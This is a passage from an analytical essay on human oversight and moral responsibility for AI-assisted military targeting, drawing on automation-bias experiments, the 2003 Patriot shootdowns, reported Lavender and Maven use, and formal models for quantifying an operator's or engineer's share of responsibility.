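The operator's situation also probably made mistakes easier than the experiments did. Every participant formed a judgement before hearing the advice, and had to change it to follow a wrong recommendation. The operator saw the picture and the label together, and the attack went ahead unless he intervened. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If operators judge themselves the same way, a system that attacks unless they intervene makes it easy to go along with an error.

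### Whether to fire

People reversed their judgements far more often in two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

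When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was below the 50% expected from guessing. This happened even though the robot's introduction had warned participants that it could be wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to military procedure. Participants tried to recall a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right, so they could not learn that the advice was worthless. Uncertainty played a part. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed theirs.

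An Australian experiment found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds each, in which a stranger approached or walked past a member of the patrol, and either shot the stranger or held fire. Some clips carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

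Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the experiment was closer to military work than a memory test is, and it suggests that people holding a weapon do not automatically defer to a label.

The two groups most likely differed because the trainees could look at the stranger and judge for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to go on. A human check seems to work when the operator has evidence of his own. The operator in the truck case had a blurred picture, so he falls somewhere between the two groups, probably nearer to Holbrook's.

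These studies all concern what people see, whereas *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examined moral judgement, and its participants had much longer to get to know their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

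Every cadet received advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The choice was also between millions of deaths, which no operator faces. But roughly half of the cadets changed their minds after reading one written recommendation, which makes it harder to argue that a human supervisor will supply firm moral judgement where the machine has none.

### Feeling responsible

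Supervisors may also take less care if they do not feel that their actions produce the outcome. Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the feeling of controlling our actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people about it or measure it indirectly. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* describes a common indirect measure called intentional binding. People perceive the interval between an action and its effect as shorter when they act deliberately than when the same movement is involuntary.

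In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. They worked without AI support, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. In the morally difficult trials, the AI influenced their decisions. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, rose in those trials, but they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

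These two results are compatible. In a hard case, the cadets could have had a strong sense that they were the ones acting and still have thought that the software shared the responsibility. Dobos and colleagues describe a motive for thinking so, which they call moral buffering. A person who leaves a painful decision to a machine can avoid some of the guilt if it goes badly.

An operator who feels less responsible for a careless strike is no less to blame for it. The cadets in Salatino's study felt less responsible even with the cautious AI, so making the software more restrained would not necessarily restore an operator's sense of responsibility.

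### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own.

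The British inquiry found several causes rather than a single culprit. The minister told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence (Hansard, 2004). Those who set the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles had made them so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had also failed, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had seemed to the airmen to be working normally.

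The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. It also thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

FlightGlobal wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working by itself, without its normal communications equipment. People still decided to fire the missile, but they could see less of the surrounding airspace than they should have.

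The human role was less clear in the second shootdown, on 2 April, when Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. People had the authority to prevent the launch but did not realise that they were causing it.

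Fox News reported that Patriots appeared to have intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. They also hit two friendly aircraft, or two of eleven engagements, which matches the 18% in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's review of the crews' performance. In a third incident that could have ended the same way, a Patriot wrongly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

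The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined all three. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role would have helped Lieutenant White, but it is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado. The operators who attacked the Tornado did choose their target, but they were shown a wrong classification and had been trained to believe it. The operator in the truck case was in a similar position.

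Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* also quotes the Board as writing that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". The Board was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it.

### Lavender and Maven

The best-known and most disputed case of a decision-support system in war is Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

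The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong. They think the way the army used Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders chose to require. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's logs.

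If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there, and checking that a target was male would have caught very few of them. The staff would have been in the loop without checking whether the target belonged on the list. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision was where to set the threshold of certainty, and commanders had made it before any analyst opened a file. In either case, the analyst's approval is weak evidence of how much control people had.

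The American Maven Smart System raises a related worry about pace. Kahn and colleagues note that about twenty people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly relied on it to get information in minutes that had taken hours or days, and the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time.

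Jungherr and colleagues mention reports of civilian casualties from these strikes, but neither they nor Kahn and colleagues link a particular death to a particular recommendation. The campaign therefore does not show that Maven's recommendations were bad or that people approved them carelessly. It does show how far the number of people per target can fall. The two thousand did not all check targets, but if twenty people now do their work, each has far less time for each target, unless the software also does the checking.

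### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operators of automated systems can act like a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operators, however, protect the technology and the organisation behind it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had very little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice.

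*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives a military version of the complaint. Its author has taught ethics to future naval officers and has seen the simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and, indirectly, to shape what the armed forces buy. The simulations included no civilians. The consultants bore essentially no responsibility for this omission, while a new lieutenant in a first battle would feel the full weight of accountability.

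The idea applies when an operator could hardly have prevented the harm but was blamed anyway. The Tornado shootdown fits the first condition fairly well, since the missile crew had a minute, poor information and training that worked against them. It does not fit the second, because official investigators mainly blamed classification criteria, doctrine, training and equipment. Investigators can identify causes beyond the operator's actions when they have the evidence and the will to do so, but their findings do not guarantee that anyone more senior is held accountable.

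The army defends its procedure for using Lavender by stressing that analysts examine every target independently, which makes each analyst the person who should have caught an error. That is fair if the analysts had the time and information to do so, but if they had only 20 seconds per target, it would put them in a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

Some operators deserve the blame they get. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. The stress may partly excuse them, but they were not being blamed for a machine's mistake.

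Kneer and Christen's experiment showed that people don't always blame the operator. So Elish has described a risk, and whether it materialises depends a good deal on who investigates and what records they can see. The operator in the truck case would be in real danger of being blamed if the investigators had only the recording of his screen, and in much less danger if they also had the annex and the trial report.

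### Unaided people make mistakes too

Defenders of these systems can reply that the people who would otherwise decide also make mistakes. The *Vincennes* case and the results from the Australian trainees support this reply. In one set of clips, the trainees were less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce these human errors. People also could not have shot down nine ballistic missiles over Iraq without automation.

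This is a good reply to anyone who compares machines with a perfect soldier. How much it proves depends on how accurate the machine is where the army uses it. Take a person who is right 72% of the time, like Holbrook's laboratory group, and who follows the machine in 58% of disagreements, whether or not it is right. If the machine is right with probability *m*, and its errors are independent of the person's, their accuracy together is:

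0.72 + 0.58 × (*m* − 0.72)

When the machine is right 90% of the time, the person and machine together are right about 82% of the time, so even uncritical trust helps the person. Their joint accuracy falls to about 59% if the machine is no better than chance. Advice helps this person only if the machine is right more than 72% of the time, and in the truck case nobody knew how accurate the machine was on farmland.

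The formula also shows that a human supervisor can make a good machine less accurate. At 90%, the machine alone beats the pair by eight points, because this person overrules it too often when it is right. A supervisor improves on a good machine only by knowing when to overrule it, which takes information that the machine lacks or has misread. A clear view of the truck's crane would have provided that information.

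Even if a machine outperformed unaided people, that would not settle who should answer for its errors. It would give an army reason to use the machine and to be honest about how much the operator contributes.

### What helps

Some evidence supports **training**, but its value depends on what is taught. Experience in the task itself seems to protect people against a system's errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment in which wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The West Point result also suggests this, with the reservations already mentioned. But the Patriot's crew were trained too, and they had learned to trust the system. A course that taught the operator in the truck case how to use the screen, but never showed him a wrong label, might have made him worse at catching one.

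**Fewer systems per operator** helps partly because alerts are less likely to coincide. Suppose that each of the twelve munitions produces one alert at a random moment in the two hours. The chance that at least two alerts come within ten seconds of each other, so that the operator has to judge two pictures at once, is about 17%. With six munitions it is about 4%. Halving the number of munitions cuts the risk by about three-quarters because the risk depends on how many pairs of alerts could coincide. In practice both figures would be higher, since armoured vehicles tend to travel together and alerts would cluster.

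But a lighter load does not keep people alert. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a test in which participants looked for undersea threats using software that flagged possible targets. The software did not improve their detection when they were alert, and when they were tired they became more confident in their false alarms.

**Displays of uncertainty** have helped clinicians in some hospitals judge how far to trust AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do, and signals of the AI's confidence were among the features that encouraged this. In three of these studies, people still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI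 Collaboration* that detailed explanations can overload people and lead them back to accepting whatever the machine recommends.

An operator also has to interpret any number on the screen. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* asks what a soldier should make of a "59% chance of attack", and whether that is enough to justify lethal force. A more serious problem is that a classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong label when a picture is unlike anything in its training data. In the truck case, a percentage might therefore have reassured the operator when he should have been suspicious. A plain warning about unfamiliar terrain would have avoided this problem.

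Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing that advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance, but it involved planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still abandoned it. Deciding first probably does little to help someone who lacks solid evidence for the decision.

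**A slower tempo** would have helped the Tornado most, if the inquiry was right that the system would soon have reclassified it. But the Patriot's crew had a reason to hurry, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them. In the truck case, the munition was circling above a vehicle that posed no danger to the operator, so the ten seconds were a choice by whoever designed or bought the system. A longer wait would have meant losing some targets that drove under trees.

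## Can a person's share of responsibility be measured?

The operator in the truck case could have stopped the attack, but he had a poor picture and little time. It seems wrong to say either that he contributed nothing or that the driver's death was entirely his doing. Several researchers have tried to calculate where a person falls between those extremes. Their formulas correct some bad guesses about who affected the outcome, but they mostly measure causal influence, which is the most minimal kind of responsibility.

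### Would a different act have changed the outcome?

Suppose a strike needs the approval of three officers, and all three approve it. It is tempting to give each of them a third of the responsibility. On the measure that the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), each officer scores 1, the maximum. The formula is

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

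where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before this person's act decided the outcome. Here N is 0, because any one officer could have prevented the strike by refusing. Someone whose act was not a cause of the outcome at all scores 0.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility score of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter scores 1/6, because five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote mattered.

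Adding a fourth officer whose approval is also necessary leaves everyone's score at 1. Scores fall only when some approvals are redundant. If three officers all approve but only two approvals are needed, each scores 1/2. If only one is needed, each scores 1/3. So requiring many people to sign does not by itself create the problem of many hands.

In the truck case, the commander's launch and the operator's failure to abort each score 1, since the driver would have lived if either of them had acted differently. The engineers' and the tester's scores depend on how the commander would have responded to a warning. If she would have called off the attack on hearing about *either* the desert images or the missing recovery trucks, the engineers and the tester each score 1 for not getting the warning to her. If she would have called it off only on hearing about *both*, either failure was enough to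 let the attack go ahead, so the engineers and the tester each score 1/2. Oddly, a more stubborn commander makes the people who failed to warn her less responsible, and an investigator would have to guess how stubborn she was.

The score also depends on how we choose to describe the events. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if we allow that Billy could throw and miss, and 1/2 if we rule that out because his aim is perfect. The same doubt would arise if two munitions had dived on the truck and one had reached it first.

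The formula also doesn't measure how *much* each person did. If a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100, both get the same score. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights to the formula for such cases, and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

### Adding what the person knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. They list the situations that a person thought possible before acting, work out the person's degree of responsibility in each one, and average the results according to how likely the person thought each situation was:

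degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

We can apply this to the commander using the invented error rates from earlier. If she believed the rate was 1%, she would have put the chance of at least one wrong strike at about 11%. Her launch would score 1 in every situation where that happened, so her degree of blame for a wrong strike is 0.11. If asking about the trials would have led her to expect a 5% error rate on farmland, then judged by what she should have known, her degree of blame is 0.46.

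Chockler and Halpern leave open which of these two figures to use. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor would have learned from the medical literature. They write that a lawyer's job is to persuade the court which state of knowledge to use. If the commander were judged by what she knew afterwards, her degree of blame would be 1, because by then she knows that a wrong strike occurred. That is a good reason not to judge her by later knowledge.

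The calculation leaves out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Two commanders who took the same risk of hitting a farmer would have the same degree of blame, even if one hoped to hit him and the other regretted the risk, or if only one had a safer weapon available.

### How often the operator departs from the machine

An army choosing a weapon needs to know how much its operators will contribute over many strikes, including future ones. Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a measure for this purpose in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They object that the 1/(N + 1) formula applies only when the set of acts and the outcome are known.

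Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A person's responsibility is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. For a weapon whose operator has the final word, this reduces to

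responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's decision to attack or not.

Suppose the machine recommends attacking half the time, and the operator is equally likely to depart from either recommendation. Then H(X) is 1. If he departs 20% of the time, the uncertainty left once we know the recommendation is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72

so he scores 0.72. An operator who departs 5% of the time scores 0.29, and one who departs 1% of the time scores 0.08. Somebody who always follows the machine scores 0.

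These figures assume that he can order attacks the machine advised against. The operator in the truck case could only abort attacks. If he aborts 20% of those his munitions propose, the same formula gives about 0.37, roughly half as much.

The score measures how independent a person's decisions are of the machine, not how good they are. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1, because nothing about the machine helps us predict what he will do. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because its output determines his decision.

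Douer and Meyer also work out what a perfectly rational operator would score, based on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other things. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as the person, the person would score below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, close to 0. When the two are equally good, the score would be between 40% and 60% if both are accurate, and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. The score is higher when both are poor because the machine adds little, so people rely more on what they see themselves.

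The operator's responsibility score also depends on his values. If the designers built a far more accurate machine to avoid missing targets, but the operator cares much more about sparing civilians, he should rely on it less. When the difference in values is very large, his score rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be futile, because the person may have hardly any effect on what happens. Their model can give in-the-loop and on-the-loop control the same score because it leaves out time. The difference matters a great deal for an operator watching twelve munitions, since a missed alert means that nothing happens under in-the-loop control but can mean that somebody dies under on-the-loop control.

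The model also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable, that the person knows how accurate the machine is, and that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's. The operator in the truck case did not know how accurate his classifier was on farmland, and the picture he was looking at came from the munition itself, so his calculated score would be a guess.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

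People do not combine evidence perfectly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the calculated scores with what people did and how responsible they felt. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, so students could not be sure which items were defective. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. The heights overlapped a lot for half the students, which made it hard for them to judge items on their own, and overlapped less for the rest. Each student did 100 rounds with a weak system and 100 with a strong one.

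| Student's own ability | System | Calculated | Observed | Felt (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except for weak students with a strong system, who should have left nearly everything to the system's light but did not. Their observed responsibility was high because they overrated their own ability, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it shows why an army should not simply try to raise its operators' responsibility scores.

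The students' felt responsibility followed the same pattern as their observed responsibility, but it depended most on how good they thought the system was, ahead of how much they had actually contributed. An operator whose instructors have told him that his weapon is reliable may therefore feel less responsible than his contribution warrants.

The students gave similar answers about other people. They agreed more strongly that a human "remains responsible" when the system was weak (5.9 out of 7) than when it was strong (5.0 among the strong judges and 4.3 among the weak judges).

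Another experiment, with 30 weak judges, tested the prediction about differing values. One strong system used the same error weights as the students, and the other raised far more false alarms to miss almost no defects. The calculated scores were 12% with the first system and 73% with the second. Across the two experiments, the calculated scores correlated strongly with both observed and felt responsibility.

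The students had up to thirty seconds for each rectangle, learned immediately whether they were right, and could lose at most two points. The experiments therefore support the model for calm, repetitive work with quick feedback. An operator who approves a strike may never find out whether the label was correct.

### Scoring a single decision

An inquiry cannot judge a single decision from an average over many. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its monitoring system. Its chief executive resigned. Such systems often raise false alarms, and whether he should have resigned depends partly on how frequent those alarms are.

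Douer and Meyer propose two scores for single events. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. To calculate it, they work out what someone should have believed on the machine's evidence alone, on the person's own evidence alone, and on both together. The closer the combined belief is to the machine-only belief, the smaller the person's share. The second score is how reasonable the person's action was, given the combined belief and how serious each kind of error would be.

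In one example, a machine reports a threat. The probability of a threat is 72% based on the machine's evidence alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. The person, who supplied 79% of the information, dismisses the alarm and turns out to be wrong. Dismissing it still gets the full score for reasonableness, because it was the better choice on the evidence, even with an 8% chance of being wrong.

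Separating a bad result from a bad decision in this way is valuable. In the truck case, a blurred picture added little to the label, so the operator's share of the information was small. Letting the attack proceed might also score as reasonable if he was entitled to believe what his instructors had told him about the system.

The reasonableness score has a technical weakness, though, because it depends on the scale of the payoffs. It divides e^U for the chosen act by e^U for the best one, where U is the expected payoff. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the less good option scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would reduce that score to about 9%, even though the same option would still be better. Somebody would also have to put a number on a civilian's death before calculating the score.

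### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some systems *no* division of responsibility can be fair. They lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among people and machines:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome can bear any responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
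- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must be large enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and machines keep reacting to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy, from 0 to 1, by multiplying two quantities: how far its actions go beyond what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest autonomy of any machine in the loop is *a*, and the smallest such loop has *n* members.

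1. Some outcomes arise only from the interaction within the loop. By attributability, nobody outside it can bear responsibility for them.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each depends on machines that nobody can fully predict.
3. By the foreseeability axiom, the members together can bear at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. So no division satisfies the axioms if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

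Once the machines in a loop are independent enough, its people and machines together foresee too little to bear all the responsibility. For a loop of three members, the threshold is an autonomy of about 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga imagine a financial firm whose trading programs have an autonomy of 0.62. Its three members can bear up to 1.14, where 1 is the whole responsibility, so the axioms can hold. If autonomy rises to 0.70, they can bear only 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the threshold on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which confirms that they programmed their formula correctly but provides no evidence about real organisations.

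The theorem does not apply to the truck case. The munition sends the operator a picture, and he may abort, but the munition does not adapt to what he does, so there is no loop. If the munitions learned from his decisions during the flight, he would form a two-member loop with each of them, and the threshold would be 0.5.

Step 2 is the least secure part of the proof. If an outcome happens nine times in ten, people can foresee it with 90% confidence even when they cannot predict what any of the machines will do. A more basic objection to the axioms involves no machines. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man could foresee this with a probability of only 1/6, so the foreseeability axiom limits his share to 1/6. Nobody else did anything, so under the attributability axiom nobody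 else can bear the rest. The completeness axiom therefore cannot be satisfied, even though the man is clearly responsible for the death.

A critic would most likely reject completeness. Oimann denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up, and three officers who each score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure have a total of 3. The officers' degrees of blame need not add up to 1 either. If the commander's blame is 0.46, the remaining 0.54 reflects the chance that nothing would have gone wrong, rather than blame left unassigned.

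Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that a system that leaves responsibility unassigned has a void, and they show that requiring a smaller total only moves the threshold. This answers someone who wants a smaller fixed total, but not someone who sees no reason to fix a total at all. The contradiction disappears if one rejects either completeness or the foreseeability axiom. One could reject the axiom on the grounds that someone who knowingly takes a one-in-six risk of killing a stranger is fully responsible if the stranger dies.

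They also point out that their impossibility result depends on assigning responsibility to individuals. It no longer holds if it is enough that the group caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. The theorem is most useful as a warning to an organisation that promises all four things at once.

### Two operators who never abort

Two operators could each supervise a hundred attacks and abort none, one after studying every picture and agreeing with every label, the other while reading a magazine. Douer and Meyer's long-run measure gives both of them 0, since each decision followed the machine's. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both of them 1 for any particular strike, since the operator supervising it could have stopped it. The measures give opposite scores, and neither distinguishes the careful operator from the careless one.

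The score for a single decision distinguishes the two operators somewhat better. If the careful operator's own evidence matched the machine's exactly, he supplied half of the information, while the one reading a magazine supplied none. But an inquiry could calculate this score only if it already knew what each operator had looked at, and it would then have little need for the score.

The two men differ in what they would have done if a label had been wrong, and no one can observe that while every label is correct. An army could test for it by planting wrong labels in a rehearsal. The careful operator would catch some of them, and his score would rise above 0.

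A person's causal influence also doesn't show what their duties were. It was the procurement official's job to read the annex. But if the official's superiors would have bought the classifier whatever the annex contained, leaving it unopened made no difference, and the official scores 0 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

The long-run measure compares one person with one machine, so a low score is easy to misread. If an operator scores 0.08, the remaining 0.92 reflects what the engineers built, what the tester passed and where the commander sent the machine. It is not the machine's responsibility in any sense that matters to the driver's family. If an army finds such a score in rehearsal, it knows that its operator is badly placed to catch mistakes and that it must rely on the engineers, tester and commander to prevent them.

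## What does responsibility require of engineers?

An operator who catches few of a machine's mistakes depends on the people who built and tested it. They work months or years before an attack, so they have time to look things up and repeat experiments. The engineers in the truck case had that time and still delivered a classifier whose error rate on farmland nobody knew. Some philosophers think the engineers had already acted wrongly by taking the job.

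### Is it wrong to design weapons at all?

Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, take opposite sides on this. John Forge's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Harming someone is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm.
2. The same is true of providing the means to harm.
3. A weapon is a means to harm, because that is what its designer designs it to do.
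4. People can copy a design anywhere and at any later time, so the designer can never have good reason to believe that all its uses will be justified.
5. Therefore designing weapons is always wrong.

Jai Galliott objects that this would also condemn car designers, since cars kill too. Forge replies that only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. A terrorist may drive a truck into a crowd, but its designer meant it to carry goods.

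The fourth step is the most important. Forge thinks Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks during the Second World War because the tanks were going to be used against the German army. Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to help suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Unlike people who make weapons for a current war, a designer also contributes to later wars that nobody has yet imagined.

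But Forge changes his standard between premises. His first premise is about whether a weapon prevents at least as much harm as it causes, while his fourth is about whether *every* use will be justified. The T-34's designers might have had good reason to expect it to prevent more harm than it caused, even if they were sure that someone would eventually misuse it. Forge could answer that nobody can estimate that balance over decades of unknown wars. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the designers did wrong.

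Galliott agrees that designers are responsible for the uses they intend or could reasonably foresee. He includes malfunctions, because anyone who designs a weapon knows it might malfunction. But he thinks people with the most knowledge and resources have the greatest duty to deal with a problem, and that if careful engineers withdraw, less careful ones will take over. Careful engineers might also build weapons that do less harm. He suggests software that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike, or that has the locations of schools and hospitals built in.

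The fear that someone worse will take the job is a weak justification by itself, since it would excuse almost any work. The prospect of safer weapons is a better justification, but it depends on what the engineers then do. The company in the truck case took the work and then skipped the most important test, so it could not defend itself with Galliott's argument.

Forge's view also leaves open, even for those who accept it, what the engineers owe the truck driver's family. He admits that he has nothing to add about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon picks out and kills civilians, because in his view the wrong occurred when the weapon came into existence.

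### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that perhaps nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals still have a responsibility to respond. Goetze compares them to the parents of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only criticised the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they didn't understand something about being parents.

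Goetze calls this *vicarious responsibility*, meaning responsibility for what someone or something else does. It comes from "moral entanglement", a relationship in which it is unclear where one's own agency ends and the other's begins. The engineers in the truck case are entangled with the classifier because they chose its training images, set its goals and decided when it had learned enough. They are also best placed to foresee and correct its errors. On this account, they owe the driver's family an apology, an explanation and, if possible, compensation. They should also correct the system and review how they build such systems, or perhaps give up military work.

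Unlike Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, this duty does not depend on a prior agreement, and engineers who take it on do not accept blame.

For Goetze, the duty is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity. Oddly, this means an engineer who regards the job as just a job would owe the family less than a colleague who is devoted to it, even if they did the same work. It seems better to base the duty on what each of them contributed and can still put right.

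The engineers in the truck case are probably to blame as well, since they knew about the desert images and could have run a test. Goetze's account is more useful for a case where they did everything properly and a rare error still killed someone. The family would still want to know what happened, and the engineers might be the only people who could tell them.

### Saying where the system works

Most of an engineer's duties come while there is still time to prevent harm. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, proposes that developers make explicit claims about a system and support each one with evidence. This is a sensible way to think about an engineer's duties in general, because an inspector can check a claim about an error rate but not a statement that the engineers were careful.

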